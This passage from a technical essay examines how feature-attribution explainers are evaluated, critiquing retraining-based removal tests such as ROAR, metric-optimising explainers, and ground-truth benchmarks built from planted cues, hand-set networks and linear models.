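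This can go wrong with the loan model. If the bank removed the form version and retrained, the new model would rely on income, which determined repayment in the bank's records, and would predict about as well as before or better. Removing income would probably make predictions worse, since the form version is only a rough substitute. An attribution that ranks income first would therefore score higher under ROAR, even though the original model mostly used the form version.

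A toy example that Hooker and colleagues offer in support of retraining has the same problem. They generated data with 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise, and only four entries of $a$ are nonzero. They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no trace of $z$. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a failure of the test. With retraining, it stayed the same until the 12 were gone.

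But the noise $\eta$ appears in all 16 features, and a least-squares model can use the 12 to cancel it. Working out the weights from their formula gives

$$w_j \propto a_j - d_j\,\frac{a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2 + 0.01},$$

which is generally not zero for the 12 features. The original model did use them, so removing them really did harm its predictions. The retrained model could cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. ROAR correctly showed that nobody needs the 12 features to predict the label, but that is a fact about the data.

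Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found another way a good explainer can fail ROAR. Suppose pointed ears are weak evidence for "cat" and strong evidence for "fox". In a picture of a cat, the ears may get a negative score because they make "fox" more likely. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so the ears are removed early from the fox pictures but stay in the cat pictures. In the altered dataset, only the cats still have pointed ears, and the retrained network can use this to recognise them. Accuracy stays high, so the explainer scores poorly. This may be part of why squaring helped in the original study, since squared scores have no sign.

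In one of their test cases, ranking pixels by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, was enough to bring accuracy 6 per cent below that of random removal. Cai and colleagues instead keep the highest-ranked pixels and retrain only the last layer of the original network. This changes the explained model much less than full retraining does and takes about a hundredth of the computation. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, with full retraining, but the explainers' scores were too similar to tell them apart.

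On three small classifiers, the new test ranked integrated gradients first, ahead of SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. On SwinT, a larger, transformer-based network, integrated gradients did no better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be nearly flat along most of the path from the baseline, or that the features may cancel out. For example, for the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give both features a score of zero because the two features stay equal along the path.

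I find their support for the new test less convincing than their criticism of ROAR. They had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to win, and they count its win in the test's favour. But integrated gradients used the same baseline that the test used for missing pixels, and neither of its rivals did.

A successor, ROAD, avoids the heavy computation of retraining by filling the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, so that the altered image looks less strange. *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD for both reasons. Cai and colleagues object that these values may not match the baseline an explainer used, in which case the test and the explainer represent an absent feature differently.

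ROAR itself is still in use. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for off-distribution inputs, though the computation it requires has kept experiments small. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it to support a new explainer and reports that accuracy on small colour photographs fell to about 30 per cent after half the pixels were removed, lower than for any rival. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies it to tables, including one of credit card defaults, but averages the attributions into a single ranking and then removes the same columns from every row. This tests a global explanation, so an explainer could get every individual customer wrong and still do well if the errors averaged out.

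### A removal test is also an attribution method

Retraining doesn't address the second main objection, that a removal test has its own way of measuring importance. Because of this, Ju and colleagues could make any of three explainers score best by changing how they altered the words of a film review. They conclude that nobody should use these tests to rank explainers, because there is no way to establish that any one method of altering the text is the faithful one.

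Rawal and colleagues derive a more general version of this result. Many metrics treat the attribution as a small linear model and check how well it predicts the real model's outputs at points $n$ in some neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_x$ of the instance:

$$\ell(\phi) = \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}_x} F\big(f(n),\; f(x) + \phi\cdot(n - x)\big),$$

where $F$ measures the error. Whichever $\phi$ minimises this sum gets the best possible grade, so one could define an explainer as the method that finds it. With squared error, this explainer turns out to be a familiar one:

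- If the neighbourhood consists of normally distributed noise around the instance, it is a form of LIME.
- As the noise shrinks towards zero, it becomes the gradient.
- If the neighbourhood consists of copies with some features set to their averages, with suitable weights, it is SHAP.

This is the result of Han and colleagues about local approximations, seen from the examiner's side.

Rawal and colleagues count PGI among these metrics, but it fits the pattern only loosely, because it uses the attribution only to decide which features to disturb and never compares the model's output with a linear prediction. It still favors some attributions over others. In the model $3a + b$ at $a = 1$ and $b = 10$, with a baseline of zero, setting $b$ to zero lowers the output by 10 and setting $a$ to zero lowers it by only 3, so a deletion test favors ranking $b$ first, as SHAP does. Equal amounts of noise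 move the output three times as far through $a$ as through $b$, so PGI favors ranking $a$ first, as the gradient does. The two tests disagree even though the model is simple enough to understand directly.

The same thing may affect much more elaborate comparisons. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) tested 15 explainers on nine metrics, using three sets of photographs and two networks. A version of integrated gradients that averages over 16 baselines of random noise came first on seven metrics. The area under its deletion curve was 0.090, compared with 0.264 for the usual black baseline. But the test replaced removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, and random noise is on average mid-grey, which is usually closer to that colour than black is. Part of the improvement might come from this similarity.

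The metrics in that study mostly gave the same winner but ranked the rest differently. For instance, among the 13 versions tested on both networks, the absolute value of the gradient came last on deletion and sixth on insertion.

### Explainers that solve the metric

If a removal test measures the quality of an explanation, it would seem sensible to search for the explanation with the highest score. Zhou and Shah did this for a classifier of film reviews. The average sentence had 19 words, which can be ranked in about $10^{17}$ ways, so they used beam search. The search tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising beginnings, tries every remaining word in second place after each of them, and so on. It looks for the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

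| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search took slightly less time than LIME. Two other metrics need no search, because occlusion provably gets the best possible score on them. One checks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the prediction, and the other compares the ranking of the words with the effect of deleting each one separately. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts such a metric would use an explainer that doesn't optimise it.

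The usual answer is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. The search might find words that happen to confuse the model in one half-deleted sentence and mean little otherwise. Zhou and Shah looked for this and found little sign of it. They also tested their rankings on a measure the search hadn't aimed at, how many words must be deleted to change the model's verdict. The average was 25.2 per cent of the words, compared with 28.1 per cent for LIME. The rankings kept their lead after the researchers shuffled them with a fair amount of noise. But Cai and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Wang in which removal sequences optimised to change the prediction as much as possible didn't reflect how the model behaved.

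Optimising for a score causes a more obvious problem when researchers later use the same score as evidence. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) trains the model itself so that its explanations score well on insertion and deletion. This may make the model easier to explain, but a good score is then weak evidence about the explainer. Kavak and Wachinger point out that DiffIG, a recent explainer, steers its calculation with a reward trained on the metric that its developers used to test it. The steering seems to have contributed little, since DiffIG kept 96 to 99 per cent of its best score without it.

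### Checking the metrics against known answers

Zhou and Shah also tested their explainer on models that had to use particular words. They gave the reviews random labels, inserted words or sentences that revealed the label, and retrained the classifier. When the clue was a single word, beam search, LIME and occlusion all found it every time. When the clue was a sentence and both labels had clues, the top of the beam-search ranking contained 67 per cent of the inserted words. The plain gradient found 70 per cent, although it had the worst comprehensiveness of any real explainer. When only one label had clues, beam search came first with 92 per cent. A high score on a removal test is therefore some evidence that an explainer can find the words a model uses, but the explainer with the highest score isn't always the best at finding them.

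Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested the metrics more directly. They trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. A tree makes each prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one pixel, so they could list the pixels involved. They treated this list as a perfect explanation and evaluated it with four metrics. The first, Region Perturbation, is AOPC with blocks of pixels. Two faithfulness metrics measure how well the scores of altered pixels correlate with the change in output, and Infidelity measures the squared difference between the scores and that change.

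| Metric | Score they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for real use, and that off-distribution inputs make them worse. They say all four did worse with textured backgrounds, but Region Perturbation's score rose slightly.

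I think these results are weaker than they look, because the answer key is open to question. Region Perturbation is an average drop in output, so even the best possible ranking may not score 1. In the loan example, the best possible score was 0.25. The researchers also weighted each pixel by impurity, which describes how well a test sorts the training data, not how much it changed this prediction. And if a pixel on the list is already black, blacking it out changes nothing, however important the tree's test of it was. As in the blame problem, a low score has several possible causes, and the answer key is one of them. Still, the researchers built the key the same way for both sets of images, so the large falls in the first two rows suggest that these metrics depend heavily on the background.

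According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Hedström and colleagues graded ten faithfulness metrics against general requirements, and a simple pixel-by-pixel deletion test did best, though not perfectly. *Unifying VXAI*, a review, found more than 400 metrics of all kinds in 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. It found no accepted way to measure faithfulness and few metrics with a threshold for a good score. The review didn't run the metrics, and it leaves the question of when they agree to future work.

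### The question a removal test answers

The objections concern what people infer from a removal test. The loan model does return 0.55 for this applicant with the current form, so a loan officer who wants to know whether the form made a difference has an exact answer. The altered application is also realistic. A hospital may likewise need to know what its model returns when a blood test is missing. If the hospital fills such gaps with the average value, a removal test that does the same measures exactly that.

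Few people need to know how a network classifies a photograph that is 90 per cent grey, and the answer may reveal little about the original photograph. A random ranking is a useful control because it leaves just as many grey pixels. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, since a network may react differently to a large grey patch than to scattered grey pixels. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two most successful explainers removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

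Zhou and Shah extend this defence by arguing that any metric defines an explainer, the one that scores best on it, and any explainer defines a metric, the distance from its output. They see the two as uses of a single concept of importance, and think researchers should study which concepts are good ones. They would evaluate explanations by their measurable benefit in practice, such as helping developers find a shortcut like the form version before they release a model. They also cite several studies that cast doubt on whether current explanations provide such a benefit.

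## Can a test be built in which the important features are known in advance?

In Zhou and Shah's experiment, only the planted words in the film reviews could predict the random labels, so an accurate classifier had to be using them. Many researchers have built similar tests. They know which features determine the labels because they make up the data, but it is much harder to make sure that the model uses those features.

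### Labels made from a known rule

The simplest approach is to label random data with a rule, train a network on the result and treat the features in the rule as the correct answer. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, did this with ten normally distributed features and four rules:

| Dataset | Log odds of a positive label | Features in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | $X_1X_2$ | 1 and 2 |
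| Orange skin | $X_1^2+X_2^2+X_3^2+X_4^2-4$ | 1 to 4 |
| Additive | $-100\sin(2X_1)+2\lvert X_2\rvert+X_3+e^{-X_4}$ | 1 to 4 |
| Switch | One of the two rules above, depending on $X_1$ | 1, and either 2 to 5 or 6 to 9 |

The XOR data are a good test of whether an explainer can handle interactions, because neither feature predicts the label without the other. The switch data require a local explanation, since the relevant features change between instances. Chen and colleagues trained a network on each dataset and checked how highly the explainers ranked the features in the rule. Every explainer did nearly perfectly on the orange-skin data. Their own method, L2X, did best on the additive and switch data. It trains a second network to select the features that are most informative about the model's output.

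All of this assumes that the network learned the rule. Chen and colleagues say they can "safely assume" so from its error rate, but their additive rule shows that a low error rate isn't enough. The sine term ranges from −100 to 100, while the other three terms together rarely exceed 10, so the first feature decides nearly every label. With the formula as printed, a network that ignored the other three features could still be right more than 99 per cent of the time, less than half a percentage point below the best possible accuracy. If the network did ignore them, an explainer that correctly gave them no importance would get a poor grade.

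Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, make the same assumption about images. They labelled each picture with a weighted count of its circles, squares and crosses, and they argue that a network that predicts the labels well must have learned the weights. To confirm this, they compared their ground truth with LIME's explanations of the network. This check is circular, because the dataset was meant to test explainers such as LIME.

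In another experiment they avoided the problem by explaining the labelling function itself instead of a trained network. Riccardo Guidotti built a benchmark this way in 2021, using sets of rules as the classifiers. This guarantees that the "model" follows the known rule. But such a classifier can only test explainers that work from inputs and outputs, and it may not behave much like a trained network.

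If there are only finitely many possible inputs, one can at least check that the network agrees with the rule on all of them. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) does this with logic gates by generating every combination of input values, so a network with 100 per cent accuracy computes exactly the intended function. Even then, the function doesn't always determine a single set of important features. Every input is necessary when an AND gate returns 1, but when it returns 0 and several inputs are false, any one of the false inputs is enough to explain the output, so there are several equally good answers.

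The function also doesn't determine how the network computes it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes a small network trained on XOR, lists 56 ways to build XOR out of simpler logical operations, and searches the network for parts that could carry them out. The results show that more than one account of the mechanism can fit the same network. This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants an attribution to reflect the steps the network went through, but it doesn't affect occlusion or Shapley values, which depend only on the outputs.

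A recent benchmark for tables has the same weakness as the older ones. *AGOP-IxG* proposes an explainer that takes the network's gradient, filters it to keep the directions in which gradients are typically large on the training data, and multiplies the result by the input. To test it, the paper uses three tasks with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. In each task a rule computes a score for each of three classes, adds some noise and picks the class with the highest score. For the linear task, the true importance of feature $j$ is

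$$g_j = \frac{|W_{c,j}\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)|}{\sum_l |W_{c,l}\,(x_l-\bar{x}_l)|},$$

where $W_{c,j}$ is the feature's weight in the score for class $c$ and $\bar{x}_j$ is its average. The nonlinear tasks use the slope of the score in place of the weight. The rank correlations with this answer key were as follows:

| Explainer | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
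| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

The answer key multiplies each input by the slope of the labelling rule. Gradient times input, in the last row, does the same calculation with the slope of the network's score, so it would match the key almost exactly if the two slopes were the same. Its correlation of 0.521 on the easiest task suggests that they aren't.

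There is no reason they should. The labels depend only on which class has the highest score, so adding the same amount to all three scores would leave every label unchanged but change the answer key. The network also fitted all its training labels, noise included, so it learned something besides the rule. AGOP-IxG put less weight on the irrelevant features than any other explainer in all three tasks. It may have done so by removing errors from the gradient, or by smoothing away things the network was really doing.

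### Features that help without predicting anything

Sometimes a model is right to use a feature that has no connection with the label. Suppose a weighbridge has to flag lorries that carry more than 9 tonnes, and its model receives each lorry's loaded weight and its empty weight. Suppose also that heavy lorries carry no more than light ones. The empty weight on its own then says nothing about whether a lorry is over the limit, but the model needs it, because

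$$\text{load} = \text{loaded weight} - \text{empty weight}.$$

An average lorry weighs 12 tonnes empty and 20 loaded, so it carries 8. A model that subtracts empty weight from loaded weight estimates that a lorry weighing 8 tonnes empty and 18 loaded carries 10. Compared with the average, this lorry's loaded weight contributes −2 to the estimate and its empty weight contributes +4. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give these values because the model is additive. Empty weight therefore counts as the more important feature, even though it is unrelated to the label, which is the load.

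Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It helps a model by cancelling unwanted variation in another feature. The 12 noise features in Hooker and colleagues' toy example were suppressors too. In a photograph, a patch of background might show how bright the scene was, which would let a network correct for the lighting on the object.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, count scores on suppressors as errors. They require an important feature to be statistically associated with the target or linked to it by construction, and they argue that people who consult explanations often expect this. That expectation is reasonable for a doctor who wants to learn about a disease, but it means the answer key describes the data rather than the model. An explanation that gave the lorry's empty weight zero would leave out half of what the model does, and it would badly mislead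 an engineer trying to find out why the model failed when someone entered the wrong empty weight.

Their benchmark consists of 64-by-64-pixel images containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. In the simplest task, the network has to tell a T in one corner from an L in the opposite corner. In another, the shapes move and rotate. In an XOR task, both shapes appear in every image, and the label depends on whether they differ from the background in the same direction (both brighter or both darker). The background is random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing gives neighbouring pixels similar noise, so a network can use the pixels beside a shape to estimate and subtract the noise on the shape itself. Those neighbouring pixels are suppressors, and the answer key counts only the shapes' pixels as important.

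Clark and colleagues tested 16 explainers on three kinds of model. Scores were usually lower with smoothed noise than with unsmoothed noise, which they attribute to suppressors. They conclude that the explainers gave importance to the wrong pixels, but if the networks used the neighbouring pixels to cancel noise, the explainers were right to give those pixels importance. The benchmark results don't show whether they did, because nobody checked what the networks used. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use only some of the shape's pixels, and they designed their metrics to be lenient about that.

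With smoothed backgrounds, an edge detector beat nearly all the explainers on the moving shapes and the XOR task. It does well because a shape with fairly sharp edges stands out against a blurry background, so these tasks partly measure how well a method finds shapes.

### Cues that a model has to use

Random labels give a much firmer guarantee. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, start with real data for two classes. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so that no model relying on the original features can have an expected accuracy above

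$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r).$$

They then add a cue that reveals the new label, such as a watermark on every positive image. A model that reliably beats $p^*$ must be using the cue. With $r = 0.5$, the original features don't help predict the new label, so $p^*$ is 50 per cent. A model could beat that by luck on a finite test set, but the chance of guessing at least 95 per cent of 200 labels correctly is less than one in $10^{43}$.

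The absence of a cue may also reveal the label. If positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative ones along the bottom, a network might use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. An explanation of that prediction should highlight the empty top strip. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any version of the cue could alter as a place where the correct attribution could fall.

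They applied this to photographs of similar-looking birds, using watermarks, blurring, pixel noise and changes of brightness or hue as cues. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95 per cent accuracy, so nearly all of the attribution for these 70 should fall inside the altered region. SHAP did best of the five explainers. On average, it placed 69 per cent of its attribution inside regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with 40 per cent for a random map. It did much better on some cues than on others. Explainers also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

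The expectation of nearly 100 per cent is slightly too strict. Accuracy depends on which class the network predicts, while an attribution explains the size of its output. Irrelevant pixels can lower the output from 0.98 to 0.96 without changing the class. The images have about 50,000 pixels and the metric adds up the absolute scores, so many tiny effects outside the region can make up a sizeable share of the total. Still, 69 per cent from the best explainer is a poor result for anyone hoping to discover an unknown artefact.

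In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. They trained a small recurrent network with attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight when the network combines them. People sometimes read these weights as an explanation. The network was right more than 97 per cent of the time, so it must have been using the articles. But the articles received only 8.6 per cent of the attention, about the same as their 7.9 per cent share of the words. One possible reason is that a recurrent network passes information along the sentence before the attention is applied. Attention to "beer" in "the beer" may therefore still pick up the article, in which case the weights would not show that the network was using it.

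This method shows that a feature must matter or that it can't help, but for most settings it doesn't give exact scores. With $r = 0.8$, a network could predict perfectly from the cue alone or combine it with the birds' real markings. Under Shapley's rule for dividing credit for the network's accuracy, the cue's share must be at least 70 per cent, but the design doesn't narrow the range further. Most of the explainers gave scores outside the permitted range for most kinds of cue.

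Researchers can easily conclude too much from such a design. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues put dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly predicted their labels, found that a network could predict the label from the background alone, and concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone, so its accuracy on the backgrounds didn't show that it ignored the animals.

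Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, settle for a comparison between two models. They pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each pairing, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scene is no help in naming the object. They also checked what each network relied on by deleting one part of the image:

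| Network | Full image | Object deleted | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy. An explainer should therefore give the object's pixels more importance for the first network than for the second. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference among the pixel-scoring methods. Guided Backpropagation's scores changed little, which matches the original weight-randomization results.

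Yang and Kim also varied how informative an object was. When a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, deleting it lowered a network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. When a dog appeared in all ten kinds of scene, deleting it made almost no difference. Explanations should therefore give the dog less importance as it appears in more kinds of scene. Grad-CAM followed this trend closely, while most of the other methods hardly responded. These comparisons test only which of two scores is larger, so an explainer could pass even if all its scores were far too high.

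In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) change some of the labels but none of the inputs. They pick two words at random, find all the reviews that contain both, and give those reviews whichever label is rarer among them. They keep a trained model only if it agrees with this rule on at least 90 per cent of such reviews, and then check whether explainers list the two words among the most important. On most black-box models, greedy removal, which looks for the words whose deletion changes the output most, did at least as well as LIME and SHAP.

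They find this surprising, since greedy removal ignores interactions and the rule is an interaction between two words. But deletion can easily detect this kind of interaction, because the rule applies only when both words are present, so deleting either one switches it off. If the rule had applied to reviews containing either word, deleting one word from a review with both would have changed nothing, and greedy removal might have missed both words.

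Unlike random labels, staining can't guarantee that the model uses the chosen words. If "cotton" nearly always appears with "candy", a model may respond to "candy" when the rule used "cotton". Sippy and colleagues reply that this harms all explainers equally and averages out over many randomly chosen rules. That is true if every explainer would report "candy" when the model uses it. But an explainer that spreads credit over correlated words, as conditional Shapley values do, would be more likely to list "cotton" even when the model doesn't use it, and would score higher despite being less faithful to the model.

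### Networks built by hand

A researcher who sets every weight in a network knows exactly what it does. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights themselves after first training a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edges. The trained network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data by using only the objects at the edges, so a list of important features based on the labelling rule would have been wrong.

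Their main hand-built network looks at an image with patches of several colours and reports which colour covers the most pixels. It detects colours with ReLU units, standard components that return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a whole number $x$ between 0 and 255,

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 if it isn't. It follows that

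$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

is 1 only when $x$ equals $N$. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, recognise an exact colour:

$$C(r,g,b)=\text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big).$$

Later layers add up the matching pixels. Every pixel of a given colour adds the same amount to that colour's score, so these layers have no interactions between pixels to divide. Because a final step turns the scores into probabilities, pixels of other colours lower the winning colour's probability. The ground truth therefore specifies whether each pixel counts for or against the winning colour, as well as which pixels matter.

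Zhang and colleagues graded explainers by a combination of how much of their attribution fell on the right pixels and how many of those pixels they found. An explainer needed at least 0.5 out of 1 to pass. The results depended heavily on settings that users often leave at their defaults:

- Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline and passed when the baseline was the actual background, a very dark grey. Occlusion also needed the right baseline.
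- LIME passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into patches.
- DeepSHAP passed if one ignored the signs of its scores. It failed when Zhang and colleagues graded the positive or negative scores separately, because it gave both signs to similar pixels in the same patch.

A failure here is much harder to blame on the model than in tests with trained networks. But gradient-based methods might do better on a trained network. In this one, each colour detector's response rises to a sharp peak at the target colour and is zero one step away on either side, so it has no well-defined slope at the inputs the test uses, and its slope is zero over most of the path from the baseline to the image. The "true" baseline also exists only because the designers chose a background colour, and an ordinary photograph has no such colour.

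Zhang and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. Many explainers are supposed to work on any model of a certain kind, so a single failure is enough to show that an explainer doesn't, but a pass proves little. The researchers also checked that explainers behaved similarly on VGG16, a trained image classifier, though they didn't know which features were important to it. They didn't test transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but think these could be built by hand too.

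A known answer can also be used to test the removal metrics. Zhang and colleagues ranked explainers by their answer key and compared that ranking with the rankings from three metrics. They used two versions of the network, one that ignored unfamiliar colours and one that responded to them erratically, as a trained network might. The third metric, sensitivity-n, checks whether the scores of groups of pixels match the effect of removing them.

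| Network's response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Erratic | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

These are rank correlations, so 1 would be perfect agreement. Off-distribution inputs made all three metrics worse, and insertion no longer correlated with the ground truth. Its correlation was weak even on the well-behaved network, so off-distribution inputs are only part of its problem.

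### Removing parts from artificial birds

FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses trained networks and asks what they do when a part of the image disappears. The images show cartoonish birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings, feet and tails, and each of 50 species has its own combination. The program that draws the birds can leave out a part and show the background behind it. The training images include birds with parts missing, so a bird without a beak isn't off-distribution. The importance of a part $S_j$ is

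$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

the drop in the network's output when the part is gone.

In their 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this to three other kinds of data. They reduce the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, which leaves 47 species that differ in shape. They turn the silhouettes into time series by walking around the outline and recording the distance from the centre at each point. For tables, they use three features that take values from 0 to 1 in steps of a hundredth. The label is positive if

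$$\tfrac12\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big)+\tfrac14\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big)+\tfrac18\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big) > 0.6,$$

and an intervention lowers one feature by a single step.

They compared nine explainers with this ground truth, each on the data it suits. The similarity score below measures how far two distributions of importance overlap, and 1 is a perfect match:

| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
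|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, window version | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, region version | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

DeepLIFT compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a baseline input, RISE averages the effects of many random masks, and T-SHAP adapts SHAP to stretches of a time series. LORE learns a small set of rules around the instance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no explainer is reliable across all three kinds of data. On the silhouettes, a second metric reverses part of the ranking. LIME has the lowest similarity but best separates important pixels from unimportant ones, scoring 0.932 where a random map would score 0.5. Miró-Nicolau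 and colleagues think this is because LIME's patches separate the bird from the background.

Because the scores come from the network's own outputs, this approach doesn't need to assume that the network learned any particular rule. It also applies to networks that perform poorly. The time-series model had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of only 0.63, but researchers can still measure how its output changes when they remove a bird's tail.

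But the formula for $g_j$ is leave-one-out occlusion. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give the same formula when they describe how explainers estimate importance. An explainer that removed the same parts in the same way would get a perfect score by definition. If a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, removing either one alone causes no drop, so the "ground truth" assigns both zero importance.

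The table shows how much the choice of intervention decides. Lowering a feature by one small step and recording the change gives approximately

$$f(x)-f(x\setminus_j)\approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j},$$

which is the gradient multiplied by a constant. It is no surprise that the gradient scored 0.980. Take an instance with values 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The first feature supplies 0.50 of the weighted sum of 0.70, which puts the instance over the threshold. But the sine curve is almost flat at 1, so lowering this feature by a step barely changes the sum. If the network followed the weighted sum, the answer key would give the first feature about 1 per cent of the importance and the second 58 per cent. Setting each feature to zero instead would put the first one far ahead.

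So these scores are one more attribution method, though a well-executed one. FunnyBirds avoids off-distribution inputs, the main practical objection to occlusion, and its scores show exactly what the network would output if, for example, the bird had no beak. It is fair to use them to grade an explainer that claims to show the same thing. But dividing the output among the parts, as SHAP does, is a different task, and a low grade doesn't show that an explainer did it badly.

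### From test models to ordinary ones

Yang and Kim argue that an explainer that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This is plausible when the failure has a general cause. For example, Guided Backpropagation would probably still highlight edges in a bigger network. The argument is less plausible when the failure comes from something specific to the test. Integrated gradients failed on the colour-counting network because of its baseline. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that Kernel SHAP's result of 0.007 on time series may be partly due to treating each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature and using a simplified background dataset.

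Rankings carry over even less well. LIME ranked near the top on AGOP-IxG's linear task but last on its two nonlinear ones, although the networks had the same design. In Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tests, the gradient nearly matched the answer key for the table but was far from it for the silhouettes. Clark and colleagues found that two networks could solve the same task about equally well yet get explanations of very different quality. The text models in these tests were small recurrent networks and classifiers that treat a review as an unordered collection of words, so the results are weak evidence about large language models.

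Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that before explaining a real model, a developer train a similar one that is guaranteed to use a known feature, and check that the explainer finds it. The bank could take its own loan applications, assign the outcomes at random, give each form a version number that matches its outcome, and train a model of the same type. If SHAP failed to give the version number a high score, the bank would have good reason not to rely on it to find such shortcuts. A success would be less informative, because the version number is the only useful feature in the test, while in the real data income is also useful and is correlated with the form version.

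## Can ground truth be taken from models simple enough to read?

When a test model has a planted cue, we know that an explainer should score the cue highly, but usually not how highly. A linear model tells us more because its formula gives a weight for every feature, and anyone can work out how it reached a prediction. Akhavan Rahnama therefore prefers to run explainers on models like this and compare their scores with scores taken from the formula. He thinks this is the only kind of test that avoids the blame problem.

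### Scores from the log odds

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, derive such scores for three kinds of model. The simplest is linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j x_j.$$

They take $w_jx_j$ as the true contribution of feature $j$ and call it a model-intrinsic additive score, or MIAS.

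Logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes, puts the same kind of sum $s = w_0 + \sum_j w_jx_j$ through a curve that turns it into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The probability isn't a sum of separate contributions. If $s$ starts at 0 and two features each add 2, the first raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 and the second from 0.88 to 0.98, so the credit depends on which comes first. But $P/(1-P)$ equals $e^s$, and taking the logarithm recovers the sum:

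$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_jx_j.$$

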